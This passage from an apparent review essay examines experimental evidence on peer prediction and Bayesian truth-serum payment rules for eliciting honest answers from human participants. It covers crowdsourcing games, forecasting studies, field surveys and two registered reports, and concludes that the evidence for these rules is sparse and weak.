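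The other main objection is that the same people played one another many times and could see what the group had been claiming, which is ideal for learning to collude. Repeated play also creates equilibria that a single round doesn't have. A crowdsourcing site can pick a new peer for every item and hide the peer's answers, as the ESP game did by pairing strangers. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the players after every round in future tests.

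Other features of the design probably made honesty less likely too. Players read that they could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. Gao and colleagues wrote the story that way because Mechanical Turk workers tend to fear that a "wrong" answer will get their work rejected, but a real requester would be unlikely to encourage workers to see false answers as acceptable. The players on fixed pay also had no one to copy, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the payments from the effect of playing with others. And the five versions ran one after another, rather than at the same time with players assigned at random.

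Even with these caveats, the result fits poorly with Miller and colleagues' argument that people would naturally settle on the honest equilibrium. Honesty was an equilibrium under every rule and most players understood the payments, but hardly any group stayed honest. Removing the most tempting ways to collude didn't bring honesty back. Kong and colleagues blame the number of equilibria. Another possible reason is that a table of payments leads people to work out how to earn more money instead of simply answering the question about sweets.

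### When the answer takes work to find

Baillon and colleagues tested the case that the Halloween game left out, in which people have to make an effort to get their signal. In 2020 they recruited 210 American students through Prolific and showed each one ten pairs of boxes of yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin toss had picked one box in each pair as the "actual" box, and the student had to say which. For example, the two boxes might hold 120 yellow and 80 blue balls between them, with most of the yellow balls in the left box and most of the blue ones in the right.

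Before choosing, participants could see one ball drawn at random from the actual box, but only if they first correctly counted the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. They could also skip the counting and guess.

Everyone received a basic payment of £3.25. One group got nothing more. A second group gained 20p for each correct choice and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group was paid by peer betting, in which a worker bets that an answer will be more common than expected. In the example, 60% of the balls are yellow, so the expected share of participants choosing the left box is 60%. If 82% of the others choose it, a participant who also chose it gains 22p, and one who chose the right box loses 22p.

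Suppose a participant thinks that the left box holds 80 of the yellow balls, and that everyone else will draw a ball and follow its colour. Choosing the correct box then earns 20p on average, and choosing the wrong one loses 20p. After a yellow ball, the left box is correct with probability 2/3, so choosing it earns 6.7p on average. After a blue ball, the other box is correct with probability 3/4, so choosing it earns 10p on average. Seeing a ball is therefore worth about 8p compared with guessing, which earns nothing on average, whether the pay depends on the truth or on other people's choices.

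Many participants on fixed pay did the counting anyway. Payment for correct choices raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 23 percentage points. Peer betting, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, raised it by 16 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 27), roughly two thirds as much. Lehmann notes that people who did the counting also chose the right box more often.

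Participants' doubts about one another may explain the gap between 16 and 23. Baillon and colleagues prove that people who bet without looking lower the reward for everyone else, because they pull the final share back towards the expected share. Participants paid for correct choices don't have to worry about that.

Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for being close to another group's median, has also done well on questions that take effort to answer. Lehmann describes a 2021 test by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people from Prolific. Each person made ten forecasts and was paid either a fixed amount, by a score against the real outcome, or by closeness to a separate team's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than fixed pay. Its forecasts were slightly but not significantly less accurate than those scored against the outcome, and people in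 these two groups spent similar amounts of time and looked at similar numbers of sources.

The separate team consisted of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Participants knew this, so they could reasonably assume that the team would be close to the truth and that they could match it by being right. Lehmann points out that this differs from the rule as designed, in which ordinary groups try to match each other. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how many Covid deaths various policies would prevent. The two teams gave similar answers, but nobody can check whether they were right.

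### Farmers, students and health surveys

Farmers in India had the strongest reason to lie in any of these studies. Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, asked them to report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would decide who got cash prizes. Farmers who earned nothing for accuracy lied in favour of their families and friends. Others were paid either by comparing their reports with facts that came out later or by a peer prediction rule that used only other farmers' reports. Both kinds of payment improved the reports by about the same amount.

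Roth and Rigol also asked whether the shadow-forecast rule of Witkowski and Parkes, which needs only three workers, rewarded honesty given what these farmers believed. They found that the farmers maximised their expected earnings under this rule by telling the truth. The finding depends on a model that Roth and Rigol fitted to the data, but it tests an assumption that most studies take for granted, that people's actual beliefs about one another meet the theory's conditions.

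The Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matches on rare answers, has had two trials with real participants, both described by Lehmann. In 2016 Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca used a modified version to pay students for grading their classmates' work. In 2023 Timko and colleagues used it to collect information from online workers about themselves. In both trials, a group told about the rule's basic features gave slightly but significantly better data. Both teams checked participants' understanding, but Lehmann doubts that this shows they understood the rule itself.

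In 2020, Mandal and colleagues tested whether peer prediction could improve long-term forecasts, where the truth arrives too late to base payments on it. They tried correlated agreement, and a hybrid of it with a proper scoring rule, on Mechanical Turk. Lehmann finds the study unconvincing. The average forecast in every group was worse than a random guess, so participants had little knowledge for any payment rule to draw out. They were also scored against average forecasts from an earlier tournament, whose members had earned money for accuracy, rather than against one another. Nothing in the study was long-term, and Mandal and colleagues inferred that the hybrid would be the most accurate method over longer periods because it kept people more engaged.

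A second study by Baillon and colleagues tested peer betting in an autumn 2020 survey that asked British residents eight questions about breaking Covid guidance, such as standing too close to others in a queue. People may forget these lapses or be ashamed of them, so a better payment rule should lead more people to admit them. Participants bet on whether the share of rule-breakers would be higher or lower than in the previous week. More people admitted to breaking the guidance than under a fixed fee, about 10% more according to Lehmann. Simply mentioning the previous week's figure did not explain the difference.

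Nobody knows how many participants had broken the guidance, so the study has to assume that more confessions mean more honesty. This is plausible, since few people would falsely admit to standing too close to strangers. But someone who had followed the guidance and thought everyone else was getting careless could also earn money by betting "yes". A separate 2025 study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang found that a Bayesian market, which is almost the same rule, made no difference compared with fixed pay.

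### Announcing that honesty pays

Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum are hard to interpret because they assure respondents that telling the truth will earn them the most, without explaining the payment rule. The rule is too complicated to explain to survey respondents, and Prelec himself suggested this approach. Lehmann calls it the *intimidation method*. The assurance would work just as well if the researchers then paid everyone at random, so a study that compares this method with a fixed fee measures the combined effect of the assurance and the payments. If respondents know nothing about the payments except the assurance, the payments can hardly have an effect of their own.

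*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest evidence on this problem because it partly separated the two. Participants on Mechanical Turk flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Those in the treatment group read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the third of respondents with the best scores would earn an extra 50 cents.

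The 2,032 people who did not see the message reported tails on 43% of their flips, and the 1,822 who saw it reported tails on 47%. Honest reports would give 50%. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they misreported about 14% of tails without the message and 6% with it.

Frank and colleagues then repeated the test with dice, paying a cent per dot. One group of about 1,000 people had no message, another had the message, and a third had the message and also saw the score for each possible answer. Reports were far from those of fair dice in all three groups, but the distance, on a standard statistical measure, fell from 387 with no message to 148 with the message alone and 101 with visible scores. The last two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported each number. In further control groups, extra pay without the message did not make people more honest.

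These experiments can't show whether the truth serum rewards honesty, because a private coin flip gives no information about other people's flips. Someone who gets tails has the same beliefs about the others as someone who gets heads, and Zhang and Chen proved that no rule of this kind can handle that case. If everyone reported honestly and predicted half heads, both answers would score 0 under the truth serum, and the extra cent would favour heads. So something other than the formula made people more honest. Frank and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that the threat of an angry god might have worked as well.

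In a third experiment, 1,904 people chose their own reward for a short quiz on US state capitals, from 10 cents to $1. Fewer people in the truth-serum groups asked for the full dollar. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, but the quiz has no true price to compare their requests with.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) found larger effects in five experiments, which Lehmann reviews. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who were told that honesty paid claimed to know fewer invented names. Some participants also earned a small sum for every name they claimed to know. This led people whose pay was otherwise fixed to claim many more invented names, but telling people that honesty paid removed nearly all of this increase.

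Another of the five experiments measured how much of their earnings people would give to charity. When the gift was real, they gave 44%. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77% without the announcement and 47% with it.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the announcement. Participants were just shown their truth-serum scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann treats this as evidence for the rule itself. It is about the only direct evidence of that kind for the truth serum, but it comes from a sample of 27 people.

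Telling workers that honesty pays can have a surprisingly strong effect. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes for untrained people who judged the quality of content online. Some schemes rewarded workers for agreeing with others, some took money away for disagreeing, and one used the truth-serum message. Lehmann reports that the message led to more accurate answers than a proper scoring rule, and that the difference was highly significant. In theory, the scoring rule gives the better incentive because it ties pay to the truth, but workers may have found a plain statement that honesty pays easier to act on.

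Other studies found that the message had a smaller effect, or none. Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on donating to a public good. With real money at stake, 40% voted to donate, compared with 81% when the vote was hypothetical. The announcement lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, about as much as warning students about the bias did. The announcement worked only on women and on people without experience of such studies. In 2022, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic paid people by the truth serum and told them that honesty pays. They found that these people's answers about health, well-being and language skills did not differ from those of people paid a fixed fee. When a form had one answer already selected, people given the announcement were slightly less likely to keep it.

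In a 2012 survey, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, and promised half of them that the truth serum would reward honest answers. This promise raised admissions slightly. The survey also asked how many of the colleagues who had used such practices would deny it. Lehmann points out that this question suggests some colleagues will lie, while the truth serum makes honesty pay only if the others are honest too.

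The announcement also raises an ethical problem because it may be false. Nobody can promise in advance that everyone else will be honest and that the rule's assumptions will hold. In one survey of energy experts, the scores did not make sense as a reward for accuracy. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise in between earned a negative score. Lehmann warns that respondents who find out the announcement was false may stop trusting researchers' instructions. Someone who answers one survey is unlikely to find out, but a moderation worker who labels thousands of images and sees the payments probably will.

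### Two tests with the plan fixed in advance

Two *registered reports* have tested the truth serum, and it failed in both. In a registered report, reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis before anyone collects the data, so the researchers can't choose whichever analysis gives the result they want.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, set out to repeat an earlier experiment by Schoenegger. It had found that the truth serum changed people's answers to four out of seven questions drawn from experimental philosophy, on topics such as free will and whether torture is ever permissible. The effect could have had several causes. The truth-serum group had a chance of earning more, and had to think about how others would answer, besides reading that honesty would be rewarded. So Schoenegger and Verheyen randomly assigned 706 people in Britain to four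 groups:

- a fixed fee of £1.15;
- the fee, plus £1 for the third of people with the best "quality scores";
- the fee, with a forecast of other people's answers alongside each question;
- the full truth serum, with the forecasts, the message and the £1 bonus.

The answers of the truth-serum group did not differ significantly from those of the fixed-fee group on any of the seven questions, though one question had a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The average effect was smaller than in the original experiment, 0.087 against 0.117 on a scale where 0.1 counts as small. The study was large enough to detect effects of about 0.1, so it can't rule out a smaller one. Other comparisons between groups showed scattered differences. For instance, the forecasting group differed from the fixed-fee group on one question, which is weak evidence that predicting other people's answers may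 change one's own. None of these differences appeared in the alternative tests that the plan also required.

The second study, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, reused the original seven questions and changed only the length of one answer scale. Its failure is therefore hard to attribute to different questions, which Lehmann suggests as a possible explanation.

In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) chose questions where they thought they knew which way people would lie. They asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements that might embarrass them, for example that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. A third of the participants got a fixed fee. The others also read the message about the truth-detecting algorithm and could earn 50p in each half of the survey if their score was in the top half. To make the promise more believable,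 some received the first bonus before starting the second half.

People paid by the truth serum agreed less with the embarrassing statements than people paid a fixed fee, though they should have agreed more if the truth serum worked. On a scale from 10 to 50, the fixed-fee group averaged 25.0 and the two truth-serum groups 23.1 and 22.9, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Paying the bonus early made no difference.

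Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who read that an algorithm would examine their answers may have tried harder to look good, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. A young and well-educated sample might think it normal to say that younger people are more productive at work, so agreeing less could be a sign of more careful thought. More careful thought should have made the truth-serum groups take longer over the survey, but with one exception they didn't. Because nobody knows what the participants really believed, the experiment can't show whether the serum made their answers less honest or changed them in some other way.

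Espinosa (2025, *Do interim payments promote honesty in self-report?*), the editor who recommended the study, urges caution in using the truth serum. Espinosa treats the reversal as a new finding that needs its own registered test, because the approved plan was to test only for an improvement.

Both studies also paid bonuses to the top scorers, as Frank and colleagues did. The truth serum's proof covers only average scores, and a bonus for top scores can reward erratic answers (see the section on effort and risk). So even a participant who knew the formula would not have had the incentive that the theory describes.

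### How strong the evidence is

Lehmann calls the evidence for these rules "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Only a few of the rules have any evidence behind them. Lehmann blames complexity, because people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand, and designers have kept adding theoretical guarantees that make the rules harder to explain.

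The only result Lehmann considers robust is that the announcement works. This now looks weaker, because Neville and Williams published a result after the review that points the other way. The successes come mostly from tasks such as coin flips and invented names, where people can see exactly what an honest answer would be. The two registered reports asked for opinions, the kind of answer for which a requester without an answer key would most want help.

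Simple rules have problems too. Players in the Halloween game mostly understood its table of four payments, and used that understanding to collude. Simple rules can also confuse people. Peer betting is one of the simplest of these rules, yet participants in the Covid survey said they understood it less well than a fixed fee. Choice matching, which its inventors designed to be intuitive, had the same problem when Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) used it to ask Warsaw residents what they would pay for solar panels, with a side question about how much they would give to reforestation. Only 54% believed that people who would pay more for one would also pay more for the other, while 25% believed they would pay less.

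The peer betting experiment with boxes is still the best evidence that one of these rules can do what a requester wants. Baillon and colleagues explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. Getting the signal took effort, and the researchers could check the answers. People worked harder than they did for a fixed fee. But the experiment took about nine minutes and each participant made ten choices, which left little time to discover that a group can earn more by betting together, although players in a Halloween game made a similar discovery in about five minutes.
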